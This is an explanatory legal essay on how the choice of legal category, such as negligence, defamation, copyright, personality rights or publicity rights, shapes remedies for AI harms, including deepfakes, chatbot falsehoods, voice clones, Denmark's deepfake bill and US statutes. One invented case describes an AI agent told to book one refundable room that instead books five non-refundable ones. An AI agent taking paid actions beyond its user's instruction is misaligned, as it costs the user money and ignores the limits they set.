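# How the choice of legal category shapes remedies for harms caused by AI

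## What does a legal category decide?

A legal category is a branch of law under which someone can bring a claim, such as copyright, defamation, product liability or consumer protection. Each has its own rules on who may sue, what they must prove, which defences the other side can raise and what the court can order. Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) often fall under several categories at once. A deepfake, for example, is a realistic AI-generated or AI-altered image, sound or video that falsely appears to show a real person. A single deepfake might copy someone's photograph, exploit their likeness, damage their reputation and breach a statute against such fakes. The choice of category can determine whether the victim gets a remedy.

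Many of the relevant categories belong to the law of torts. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a briefing for the US Congress, defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognised harm to persons or property. Contract law and special statutes cover much of the rest. This vocabulary comes from common-law systems, which descend from English law and include the United States, Canada and Australia. Continental European countries rely on detailed civil codes instead. Some of them share many doctrines with the common law, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* singles out France for its fundamentally different ways of handling the same problems. A transatlantic comparison therefore has to consider what a rule does as well as what lawyers call it.

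### Three invented cases

In case A, somebody uses an AI tool to put a private person's face into a fake sexual video.

In case B, a chatbot tells users that a small company is facing a lawsuit for fraud. There is no such lawsuit.

In case C, a traveller uses an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text or images. The traveller tells the agent to book one refundable hotel room, but it books five non-refundable rooms.

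The cases involve different kinds of injury. The person in case A loses dignity and privacy but may not lose any money. The company in case B loses reputation and then customers. The traveller in case C loses only money, and the hotel bill shows how much.

Case B closely resembles a lawsuit that Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, filed against Google in March 2025. Google's AI-written search summaries had stated that the state's attorney general was suing the installer for deceptive sales practices. According to the complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the attorney general had never sued the company, and none of the four web pages that Google cited supported the statement.

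### Five questions

Under any label, a claim has to answer five questions.

A legal category decides which people or bodies may bring a claim, a power lawyers call standing. In case A, the obvious claimant is the person whose face appears, but a category based on ownership of photographs might give the claim to the photographer.

The legal category affects whom the harmed person can sue. In case A, the possible defendants include the person who made the video, the tool's developer and the website that hosts the video. In case C, they include the developer and the deployer, the business that put the agent to use with customers.

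A legal category decides what the claimant must prove. Each category has a list of elements, and the claimant has to establish all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of battery, where the claimant must show that the defendant intended to cause harmful or offensive contact and that the contact resulted. The encyclopedia gives the standard of proof in tort as "more probable than not", well below the standard for a criminal conviction.

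The legal category decides which defences can defeat a claim, even when the claimant proves every element. Consent or self-defence, for example, can defeat a claim for battery. Online services may also invoke platform immunity, which protects them from liability for content that others supply.

What can the court order? It may award money, forbid conduct, require the removal of material or simply declare what the parties' rights are.

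Most tort disputes settle before trial, so few claimants get a court's answer to all five questions. The answers still affect settlements, because each side bargains based on what it expects a court to decide.

### Carelessness and strict liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Open Casebook's *Negligent Torts* describes reasonable care as what an ordinary, prudent person would do in similar circumstances. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. To prove causation, the claimant has to show, among other things, that the injury would not have happened without the breach (the "but for" test). In case C, the traveller might argue that a careful developer would have made the agent ask for confirmation before it paid for five rooms.

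Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, and product liability is the standard American example. According to the Congressional Research Service, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was a commercial seller of such products and sold this one, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. A traveller who relies on product liability therefore doesn't have to show that the developer was careless, but must prove that the agent was a product and that it was defective.

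AI makes some of this proof harder. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) compares the burden of proof under fault-based, strict and product liability, and finds that opacity, unpredictability and continuous learning can make it harder for a victim to show fault, a defect or a causal link. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes an emerging consensus that conventional liability rules, including strict ones, are poorly suited to autonomous systems. It points to the European Union, which revised its Product Liability Directive but never adopted a proposed AI Liability Directive. AI adds the most difficulty when nobody can reconstruct how a system produced the harm. It adds less in case B, where the false sentence is visible on the screen and the parties are more likely to argue about fault and loss.

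### Money and orders

Compensatory damages are money meant to make up for the claimant's loss. Statutory damages are a sum or range fixed by law, payable without proof of actual loss. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

The usefulness of each remedy depends on the injury. The traveller in case C wants the money back and has no use for an injunction. The person in case A may have no lost income to show, so statutory damages and an order against further distribution could be more useful than a right to compensation. The company in case B probably wants compensation for past losses and an end to the false statement. Wolf River Electric asked for both, and needed different legal categories to do so. It sought more than $50,000 on each of its three defamation counts, and an injunction and legal fees under Minnesota's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. In a further count,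 it asked for a declaration that Google must remove the statements, reasoning that search engines will not take material down without a court order.

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) sets out a well-known theory of the difference between stopping conduct and paying for it. When two people's interests conflict, such as one neighbour's wish for noise and another's for silence, the state has to decide which of them has the entitlement, meaning whose interest prevails. It must then decide how to protect that entitlement, and the paper describes three ways of doing so.

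Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder, who can set any price or refuse to sell. If this rule applied to deepfakes, a film studio would need an actor's permission before making an AI replica of the actor's voice, and a court would stop a studio that went ahead without it.

Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the entitlement by paying an amount that a court or another public body sets. The studio could release the replica without asking the actor, who would receive a fee but could not negotiate it.

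An inalienable entitlement is one that the holder may not sell. For example, a legislature might refuse to recognise any contract in which a person sells the right to make sexual deepfakes of them.

These rules often apply to the same thing in different circumstances. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a private buyer of a house needs the owner's agreement, the government can take the house for a public purpose if it pays, and the owner cannot make a valid sale while drunk. A right against deepfakes can also combine rules, with an injunction against future copies and damages for those already in circulation.

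Calabresi and Melamed argue that a state might let people take first and pay later mainly because of the cost of bargaining. They imagined a town of 100,000 citizens who would each pay $100 for a park, $10 million in all, on land divided among 1,000 owners. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, so everyone could gain from a sale. The sale may still fail because enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million. A price set by the state solves that problem. Accidents raise a similar problem, since a driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone the car might hit. The developer in case B is in a similar position to the driver, because it cannot buy permission from every company its chatbot might misdescribe. The maker of the video in case A, however, knows whose face it is and could have asked for permission.

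Liability rules may also undervalue what a deepfake victim lost, because an official valuation tends to follow the market and the holder may care about the thing for other reasons. Calabresi and Melamed mention a landowner who values a plot at $12,000 out of sentiment when neighbours sold identical ones for $10,000. The gap could be far wider for a private person's face, since the market licence fee might be close to nothing, while the person in case A would not have agreed to the video at any price. Calabresi and Melamed give further reasons for inalienability, including harm to third parties and the judgement that some people need protection from their own bargains.

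Scholars still disagree about the economics. *Optional Law in Property* describes a long line of articles arguing that Calabresi and Melamed were wrong to think property rules more efficient when bargaining is easy, and a reply from property scholars that such rules should nonetheless be the default in property law. Whichever side is right, the three definitions help determine whether an AI statute or ruling lets victims refuse the harm or only claim compensation for it.

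### Case B under two labels

Suppose the company in case B lost several customers who read the chatbot's answer. The table gives a simplified comparison of the company's claim in negligence and in defamation under general American rules.

| Question | Negligence | Defamation |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue? | The company, if the defendant owed it a duty of care | The company, as the subject of the statement |
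| Whom? | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | Whoever published the statement |
| What must the company prove? | Duty, breach, causation and a type of injury that negligence covers | A false and damaging statement of fact about it, publication to others and some degree of fault |
| What excuses the defendant? | For example, the company's own carelessness | For example, a legal privilege to make the statement |
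| What can the court order? | Compensation for proven loss | Compensation for lost business and reputation, sometimes without proof of a specific loss |

The negligence claim is likely to fail because of the type of injury, and proof that the developer was careless may not help. Nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, so the company's loss is purely economic. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses, including lost revenue.

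Defamation law protects reputation directly, so the same lost sales become evidence of damage. Wolf River Electric's complaint describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, and in a letter to Google the firm put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million. The firm also claimed presumed damages, which require no proof of specific financial harm. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the case as considerably stronger than earlier ones of its type, because the firm appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had moved it too late, without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone. A German court held Google liable over AI summaries that, according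 to ASIS International (2026), falsely tied two publishers to fraudulent schemes. Google was contesting that ruling in June, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### Who chooses the label

The claimant makes the first choice of legal category by deciding what to plead. In January 2026 the radio and podcast host David Greene sued Google in a California state court. He alleged that NotebookLM, a Google product that turns documents into AI-narrated podcasts, used a male voice that imitated his. He brought two claims under the right of publicity, which controls the commercial use of a person's name, image or voice, and also claimed unfair competition and unjust enrichment. He did not plead copyright. Google responded that the case was about copying his recordings, which would have made it a federal copyright matter.

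A judge then has to decide whether the label fits. On 23 July, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer rejected Google's argument. Greene's claims concerned the product's output, a voice like his own, and copyright does not cover a voice. Greene could also have sued for copyright infringement, but a claimant is "free to selectively plead claims" to stay out of federal court. If he had complained that the copying itself was an unfair practice, however, copyright law would have displaced that part of his case. The order settled only which court would hear the dispute, and Breyer did not rule on Google's separate argument that Greene had no valid claim.

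Anthropic had lost a similar argument in March. The forum site Reddit had sued it in contract and tort for scraping posts to train its Claude model. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that another judge in the same district refused to treat those claims as copyright claims.

Judges tend to start from existing legal categories when a technology is new. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that the activist Robby Starbuck could proceed with a defamation suit over statements by Google's Bard chatbot. She called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but held that its early stages depend on ordinary defamation precedents (quoted in Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

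A legislature can also create a new legal category. On 7 May 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make people appear naked, with 197 lawmakers in favour and one against. The developer xAI sued five days before the law was due to take effect. The court refused to suspend the law and later denied a preliminary injunction, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge gave xAI's delay as one reason, writing that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner.

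Claimants rarely have to choose just one category. In US federal courts, Rule 8(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title III. Pleadings and Motions*) lets a party state as many separate claims as it has, even inconsistent ones. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2016) corrected a trial judge who had ruled otherwise. The company in case B could therefore plead both negligence and defamation, so that one can proceed if the other fails, although a court would not normally compensate it twice for the same lost customer.

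## Can copyright protect a person's face and voice?

Copyright gives the author of a creative work control over copying, adapting and publishing it. The author of a photograph is normally whoever took it, and appearing in the picture doesn't give a person any share of the copyright. In case A, where somebody put a person's face into a fake sexual video, ownership therefore depends on who took the original picture. If it was a selfie, the person in case A probably owns the copyright. If a friend took it, the friend owns the copyright. If a professional took it, the owner is usually the photographer or the photographer's employer.

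Under current Danish law, too, the photographer has the exclusive right to copy and publish a photograph, as the Ministry of Culture explains in its *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*. The exception is a commissioned portrait, which the photographer may not publish without the consent of whoever ordered it. Even this exception may not protect the person shown, since a parent or an employer may have ordered the portrait.

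Copyright in a photograph covers the picture, not the face. A video that visibly reuses a photograph may infringe its copyright. But an AI tool that has learned a face from dozens of photographs can produce a video that shares no lighting, pose or framing with any of them, and the owner of one photograph would struggle to show that the video copied it. Similarly, US copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, and section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone make an independent recording that imitates them. This fits Judge Breyer's view, in the radio host David Greene's case against Google, that copyright does not cover a voice.

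A fake may infringe the copyright of someone it has not harmed. If the maker in case A pasted the face onto a scene from a commercial film, the film's producer could claim infringement, even though the fake humiliated someone else.

### Why victims use copyright anyway

Copyright is attractive because US law gives copyright owners a fast procedure, called notice and takedown, for having infringing material removed. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website does not owe damages for infringing material its users post if it meets certain conditions. One is that it removes the material quickly once the copyright owner sends a valid notice.

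The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the offending post, give contact details, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner. They do not need a court order or a registered copyright. The uploader can answer with a counter-notice, and the site will normally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the sender sues. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address, and consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, which may deter someone who posts fake sexual videos anonymously.

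Websites take these notices seriously because US platform immunity does not cover copyright. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Individual victims rarely qualify for them because the owner must normally have registered the work before the infringement began. Few people register their selfies, so for most victims the notice is more useful than a lawsuit.

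In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues measured how much difference the copyright label makes. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images on the social network X, then reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under the site's policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported as copyright infringement within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after more than three weeks.

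The images were comparable, so the reporting route is the most likely explanation for the gap, but the sample was small and came from one site. The audit also tested reports in which the complainant claimed to own the image, which a victim can't truthfully claim if a friend took the photograph.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for these requests. The person in case A therefore no longer needs copyright to get a video taken down in the United States, though someone shown fully clothed in a fake investment advert might still need it.

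### Denmark's bill

Denmark proposes to add a right for the imitated person to its Copyright Act, which would keep the removal route but change who can use it. The government and six other parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025. The first version was to take effect on 31 March 2026, according to *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, an article by the Swedish law firm Lindahl. The version that Denmark notified to the European Commission moved the date to 1 July 2026.

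The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced the bill in parliament on 8 October 2026 and hoped it could take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Any account of the law passing before 8 October is therefore wrong. On 7 December, the lawyer Peter Gustav Olson wrote of a "new deepfake regime" in *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (2026), which would fit an adopted law but does not establish that parliament has voted.

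The notified draft contains two new rights. Section 73a, the general one, would require a person's consent before anyone could make available to the public a realistic, digitally generated imitation of that person's appearance, voice, movements or other physical characteristics. It would protect every natural person, including foreigners, and would apply even if the publisher acted unintentionally.

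An imitation counts as realistic if people could confuse it with the real person. According to the ministry, neon-green skin and pink eyes make confusion much less likely than subtle changes such as discreet fangs or elf ears. A clear statement that the content is artificial also counts against confusion. The right covers only publication, so making a fake and showing it at a private party would not breach section 73a.

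Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the publisher must prove it. The person can withdraw it at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier publication unlawful. If the consent was part of a contract, general contract law also applies.

The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of society or of people in power. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could specifically and seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as life, health, privacy, reputation or property. The ministry's examples are a fake chief of police who encourages vigilante justice and a fake celebrity who urges people to make large financial transactions. Publishers are more likely to be exempt if the imitation is clearly a joke. In a video, both the picture and the sound should make this clear, because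 many people watch social media with the sound off. A publisher could lose the exemption even without realising that the fake was dangerous misinformation.

Somebody turned a photograph from Stampe's profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She told the news agency Ritzau that such a video may carry a satire label at the end or appear on a satire page, but that she still found it a serious intrusion. According to B.T., she conceded that the line would be hard to draw and said the courts would have to do it. She had taken the photograph herself, so ordinary copyright might have given her a claim, but it would have given her none if the maker had used a press photographer's picture.

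The protection would last until 50 years after the year of the person's death. The ministry wanted to protect surviving relatives and prevent fakes from distorting the historical record, but thought a perpetual right would restrict expression too much. News organisations could reproduce an imitation when reporting on current events requires it.

The second right, section 65a, protects performers against realistic digital imitations of their performances, such as a singer's vocals or an author's reading from a book. Human tribute bands could continue to perform as they do now. A fake television interview with a singer, speaking as a private individual, would normally fall under section 73a. The draft also extends performers' protection to artists whose acts are not based on a literary or artistic work. The ministry is particularly concerned about musicians, and describes a growing number of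 tracks on streaming services that copy a singer's voice exactly and compete with the singer's own music.

The two rights differ mainly in how far the holder can trade them and in what a court can award.

| | Section 73a: everyone | Section 65a: performers |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Appearance, voice, movements | An artistic performance |
| Licensing | Individual consent, which the person can withdraw | Transfer and collective licensing under copyright rules |
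| Parody | Satire exemption, with the misinformation limit | Existing copyright exception for parody, caricature and pastiche |
| Money | General Danish law of damages | Copyright remuneration and damages |
| Court orders | Withdrawal, destruction or removal from a platform | The same |
| Criminal penalty under the Copyright Act | None | None |

A performer whose imitator acted intentionally or negligently could claim a reasonable payment for the use and compensation for further loss. In setting that compensation, the court would consider both the performer's lost profits and the imitator's unfair gains. It could add compensation for non-material harm, such as humiliation. Section 73a gives everyone else no new claim for money, so they would have to seek damages under general law. They would still have a claim, because Danish courts already recognise an unwritten principle that both public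 and private people may receive compensation for non-material harm when somebody unlawfully publishes their picture.

News reports suggest that the October bill kept the main design. B.T. describes one protection for all citizens and another for artists' performances. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes an exemption for satire, parody and political or social criticism that does not apply where misinformation poses serious dangers to others. The split over damages and the 50-year term come from the notified draft and apply to the October bill only if the ministry kept them.

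### A legal ground for removal

In its notes to the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the ministry writes that the rules creating the new rights are "intended primarily to activate" the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services handle illegal content. Stampe likewise presented quick removal by social media platforms as a central aim.

The DSA provides a procedure for dealing with illegal deepfakes, but other EU laws and national laws define which ones are illegal, as the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explains. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service of content they consider illegal, but they must give a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why. If a careful host could see from the notice that the content is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about it. The host then has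 to act promptly or risk losing its immunity.

A simple rule makes it easier for victims to report a video to its host. A victim who relies on defamation law may have to explain what the video implies, why that is false and how it damages their reputation. Under section 73a, the victim could state that the video is a realistic imitation of them and that they never agreed to it. A content moderator can check the imitation by watching the video, and if consent is disputed, the publisher must prove it. If the video could plausibly be satire, however, the host would face much the same legal question as before.

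A notice under the DSA has to give the exact location of the content, so a victim may need to send a new one for each copy. The DSA also doesn't set a fixed deadline like the 48 hours in the American statute.

The copyright label matters less under the DSA procedure than it did in the audit of X. Section 512 of the US act covers only copyright, so an American victim without a copyright cannot use it. The DSA procedure covers content that breaches any applicable law, so Denmark could have put section 73a in a privacy statute and platforms would have had the same duty to respond to notices. The label matters more for performers, because section 65a would also bring in the EU rules that make large content-sharing services liable for copyright infringements on their platforms. The draft does not extend those rules to section 73a.

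The ministry's reasons for choosing the Copyright Act are mostly practical. The general right is closely related to the performers' right, and the Act already governs much of the material used to make deepfakes. The ministry proposes renaming it the "Copyright etc. Act" because the new rights are not copyright and one of them is a personality right, which protects a person's dignity and identity. Academic critics have put more weight on the rights' placement in the Copyright Act. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, describe section 73a as an attempt to give individuals intellectual property protection.

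### The Dutch alternative and the case against both

The most persistent critic is Bernt Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor of intellectual property law at the University of Amsterdam. *Deepfakes* (Hugenholtz, 2026) compares the Danish plan with a Dutch bill that treats a person's likeness more like ordinary intellectual property. Both would create a neighbouring right, a right set out alongside copyright for someone other than an author. The Dutch right would last for 70 years after death. People could license it under the contract rules that apply to authors, and in film productions they could transfer it outright. In the explanatory memorandum, the bill's drafters present deepfakes partly as a business opportunity and mention the digital versions of the bands ABBA and Kiss.

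Hugenholtz first objects that intellectual property exists to reward people for creating things, and nobody creates their own face. He thinks the reason to protect a likeness is privacy. The European Commission took a similar position in its comments on the Danish draft, dated 3 February 2026 according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). In the passage Hugenholtz quotes, the Commission wrote that protecting personal characteristics "seems to be in contrast with the underlying rationale that informs copyright legislation". It accepted that a right to stop imitations might serve other public interests. The EU notification procedure requires Denmark only to take the comments into account as far as possible, so they do not block the bill.

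This objection alone is mainly about keeping legal categories tidy, and a victim who gets a video removed is unlikely to care which statute the lawyer cited. Hugenholtz's argument about trade matters more in practice. Copyright exists to create a market in which owners sell permission, so he expects a licensable right in one's likeness to encourage deepfakes. He imagines technology companies buying the rights of ordinary people and later selling deepfakes of the dead to their relatives at premium prices. Longer terms make these rights more valuable. Charlie Chaplin and Elvis Presley both died in 1977, so a 70-year right in their likenesses would last until the end of 2047, while the Danish term would end in 2027.

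Under Calabresi and Melamed's scheme, the Dutch bill creates a property rule. Denmark's section 73a starts from the same rule but makes any sale less secure, because the seller can withdraw consent. Hugenholtz acknowledges this difference, describing the general Danish right as one of strict consent and the performers' right as assignable and licensable. His warning about a market in ordinary people's faces therefore applies much more strongly to the Dutch bill. It still applies in Denmark, because the ministry's notes allow a person to transfer by agreement both the consent and the right to later use of an imitation.

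Hugenholtz also doubts that ordinary people need a new right. His August 2025 Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands*, lists existing remedies under image rights, data protection law, tort law and several criminal offences. The post cites a 2022 study for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, which found that Dutch law already offered enough rights and sanctions against deepfakes. The study identified enforcement as the real problem, because the people who make deepfakes are often anonymous and abroad.

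The post reached the Danish parliament. In a written question published in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, the minister was asked to explain why a bill against sharing imitations belonged in a body of law that exists to support sharing and paid use. The government's public answer to this criticism is its original aim. In the June 2025 agreement, published by the culture ministry, Kulturministeriet, the parties wanted a clear legal basis for anyone to have realistic imitations removed.

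That answer addresses the argument from enforcement better than the argument from purpose. If the maker is anonymous, a right to sue the maker is of little use, whichever statute it comes from, but the victim can identify the platform and send it a removal notice. The need for a clear rule does not explain why the rule should be part of copyright law, though, since a rule in another law would also work under the DSA.

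### What changes for the person in case A

Suppose the maker of the video in case A used a photograph taken by a friend and posted the result on a large platform in Denmark. Under ordinary copyright, the friend would have to complain. Section 73a would solve this problem of standing by giving the claim to the person whose face appears. How the AI tool learned the face would not matter, because the test is whether the result looks like the person.

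The improvement over Danish law as a whole is smaller. Section 264e of the Criminal Code already makes it an offence to share, without justification, sexual material that improperly manipulates a person's appearance, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison. Criminal content counts as illegal content under the DSA, so the victim can already base a removal notice on that offence. Section 73a would make the notice simpler because the victim would not have to show intent or impropriety. It would add more in cases that are neither sexual nor clearly defamatory. Stampe mentioned the politician Karsten Hønge, whose likeness people had misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland.

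The person in case A would also gain little from owning a tradeable right. Hugenholtz cites an estimate that 90% of deepfakes are pornographic, and most of the people in them do not want to license anything. Compensation for non-material harm is the part of the performers' package that would help, but under the notified draft, non-performers would have to seek it under the unwritten principles. Even an actor might not be covered by the performers' package, because a fake sexual video does not necessarily imitate an artistic performance.

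The confusion test could be a more serious weakness. A site that openly advertises its videos as deepfakes, or a maker who adds an "AI-generated" banner, could argue that no viewer would mistake the video for a real one. The ministry's notes are not entirely consistent about labelling. According to one passage, clear labelling would normally take an imitation outside section 73a, but according to another it only makes confusion less likely. Labelling helps when the harm is deception, as with a politician's invented speech. It does much less for someone in a sexual video, who may feel just as exposed when every viewer knows that it is fake. This gives practical support to the objection that likeness belongs with privacy, since a privacy rule would not have to depend on whether anybody was fooled. If a court accepted the labelling argument, the person in case A would have to rely on section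 264e, which has no confusion test.

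## What changes when likeness is a personality or publicity right?

If the right belongs to the person shown, it no longer matters who took the photograph. Much of continental Europe treats this right as a personality right based on dignity, while the United States mostly treats it as a right of publicity based on commercial value. That basis affects who can sue, whether the holder can sell the right and how a court measures the loss.

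### Dignity and market value

Germany treats likeness as a personality right. A 1907 statute forbids publishing a person's picture without consent, with exceptions for uses such as news. Since the 1950s, German courts have also recognised a general personality right based on the constitutional protection of human dignity. An unknown person has the same basic right as a film star, and doesn't have to show that the publisher made money. A court can order the publisher to stop and, if the intrusion is serious, award money for the humiliation. People can charge for permission to use their image, but they cannot transfer the personality right.

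A right based on dignity is harder to justify once the person is dead. In France, the right in one's image ends at death, and relatives can sue only over an injury to themselves. In Germany, close relatives control the use of pictures for ten years after the death. Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in 1999, when it held that heirs can claim damages for unauthorized commercial use. Marlene Dietrich's daughter had sued the producer of a musical about Dietrich for licensing her mother's name for merchandise, including a special-edition car. The court later limited this protection to ten years too. European personality rights therefore have a commercial side, although it is secondary.

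In the United States, the commercial side came first. A federal appeals court named the right of publicity in 1953, in a dispute between two chewing-gum companies over pictures of baseball players. The court held that a player could grant the claimant company an exclusive right to use his picture, and that the company could enforce this right against its rival.

The right is a matter of state law and varies widely. Pennsylvania's statute covers only people whose name or likeness has commercial value. California protects a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years, while some states offer no protection after death. Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues "Digital Replica" Report* notes that the Office found that states also differ in how they accommodate free speech, and that it cited scholars who call the case law "a confusing morass".

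The table compares the two traditions in simplified form.

| Who wants to sue? | German personality right | US right of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown person | Yes, for an order and, in serious cases, money for the intrusion | In many states, but usually only over commercial use, and the market value may be tiny |
| Celebrity | Yes, and can also claim a licence fee for commercial use | Yes, typically for the market value of the use or the profits from it |
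| Heir | For a limited time | Depends on the state |
| Record company | Generally not as owner of the right | Often, if the artist has licensed or transferred the right to it |

### A voice clone under several laws at once

Two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, tested many of the available American legal categories in one lawsuit against Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated narration. On 10 July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken ruled on Lovo's motion to dismiss in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025).

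According to the actors, Lovo's representatives approached them anonymously on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. Lehrman received $1,200 for recordings that the buyer promised to use only for academic research. Sage received $400 for recordings that the buyer said were test scripts for radio adverts and would stay inside the company. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. They discovered that Lovo was selling clones of both their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

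| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | It covers commercial use of a living person's voice, including a digital clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo allegedly misled subscribers about their right to use the voices |
| Copyright: playing Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used the actual sounds to promote itself |
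| Copyright: training the AI | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint did not explain what training involves |
| Copyright: the cloned voices | Failed | Copyright in a recording does not cover new sounds that imitate it |
| Copyright: helping customers infringe | Failed | The actors did not show that any customer had copied the original recordings |
| Federal trademark law: false association | Failed | The voices were the product being sold and did not work as a brand |
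| Federal false advertising law | Failed | The alleged falsehoods were not of a type the statute covers, or the actors had not shown them |
| Fraud | Failed | It repeated the contract claim and identified no recoverable loss |
| Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition | Failed | The Civil Rights Law displaces such claims |

The actors' strongest claim over the clones themselves therefore came from the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. New York's legislature passed it because the state's courts did not recognise a right of privacy. Oetken quoted an earlier ruling that the law protects a person's identity and "not merely a property interest". So the American claim that fitted best was partly a personality right, though only against commercial uses.

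Lovo argued that this law did not cover digital clones of living people, because a later amendment mentioned only digital replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed, reasoning that the legislature had no need to mention living people because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a person's portrait.

The time limit was a more serious obstacle. A claim under the Civil Rights Law must be filed within one year of first publication, and Lovo had published much of the material more than a year before the actors sued. Oetken let the claim continue because the software kept producing new clips, each of which might count as a fresh publication. For the copyright claims, the actors had three years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the infringement.

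Lovo told subscribers that they were getting full commercial rights to the voices, and this statement led to opposite results under federal false advertising law and New York's consumer law. The federal law covers only statements about things like a product's nature or quality, and Oetken held that licensing status was not one of them. New York's law has no such limit. Subscribers could be liable to the actors for using the clones, so they had allegedly received less than they paid for. The actors could sue over this, even though Lovo had misled its customers and not them, because they said they had lost business as a result of the false promise.

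The trademark claim failed partly because Oetken worried about the consequences of allowing it. A newcomer who happened to sound like Lehrman might be sued. Owners can also sell trademark rights. Oetken described how the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his rights to the Cousteau Society, which later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. In another case, a court ordered a social media influencer to give her accounts to a company that had bought trademark rights in her name, although an appeals court later set aside part of that ruling.

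At this stage, Oetken had to assume the actors' account was true, so the ruling does not establish that Lovo broke any law. It also left open whether training on the recordings would be fair use, a defence to copyright infringement.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee, the centre of the country music industry, has gone further than New York. Its Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, in force since 1 July 2024, added voices to a 1984 statute that protected names, photographs and likenesses. The Act covers simulations of a person's voice as well as recordings of it.

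The Act applies to more than advertising. Anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing the person has not authorised it, can be liable. So can anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without authorisation. A claimant can ask for an injunction, compensation for actual losses and the defendant's profits.

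An unknown Tennessean has the same right as a star, but the Act is clearly designed with the music business in mind. The right is property that people can freely license or transfer during their lifetime. It passes to their heirs for ten years and continues after that for as long as somebody keeps using it commercially. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on the artist's behalf. This can help a singer who can't afford a lawsuit, but the company may care mainly about sales.

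### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. It first appeared as a discussion draft in 2023, and the 2026 bill is its fourth version, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026 (Donaldson, 2026). The description below follows the committee's amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), published on 24 June.

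Every individual, living or dead, would have a right over "digital replicas" of their voice or visual likeness. A digital replica is a new, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as that individual. It must show the person in something they did not perform, or change the fundamental character of something they did perform. As in the Danish bill, the right would cover publishing a replica but not making one in private.

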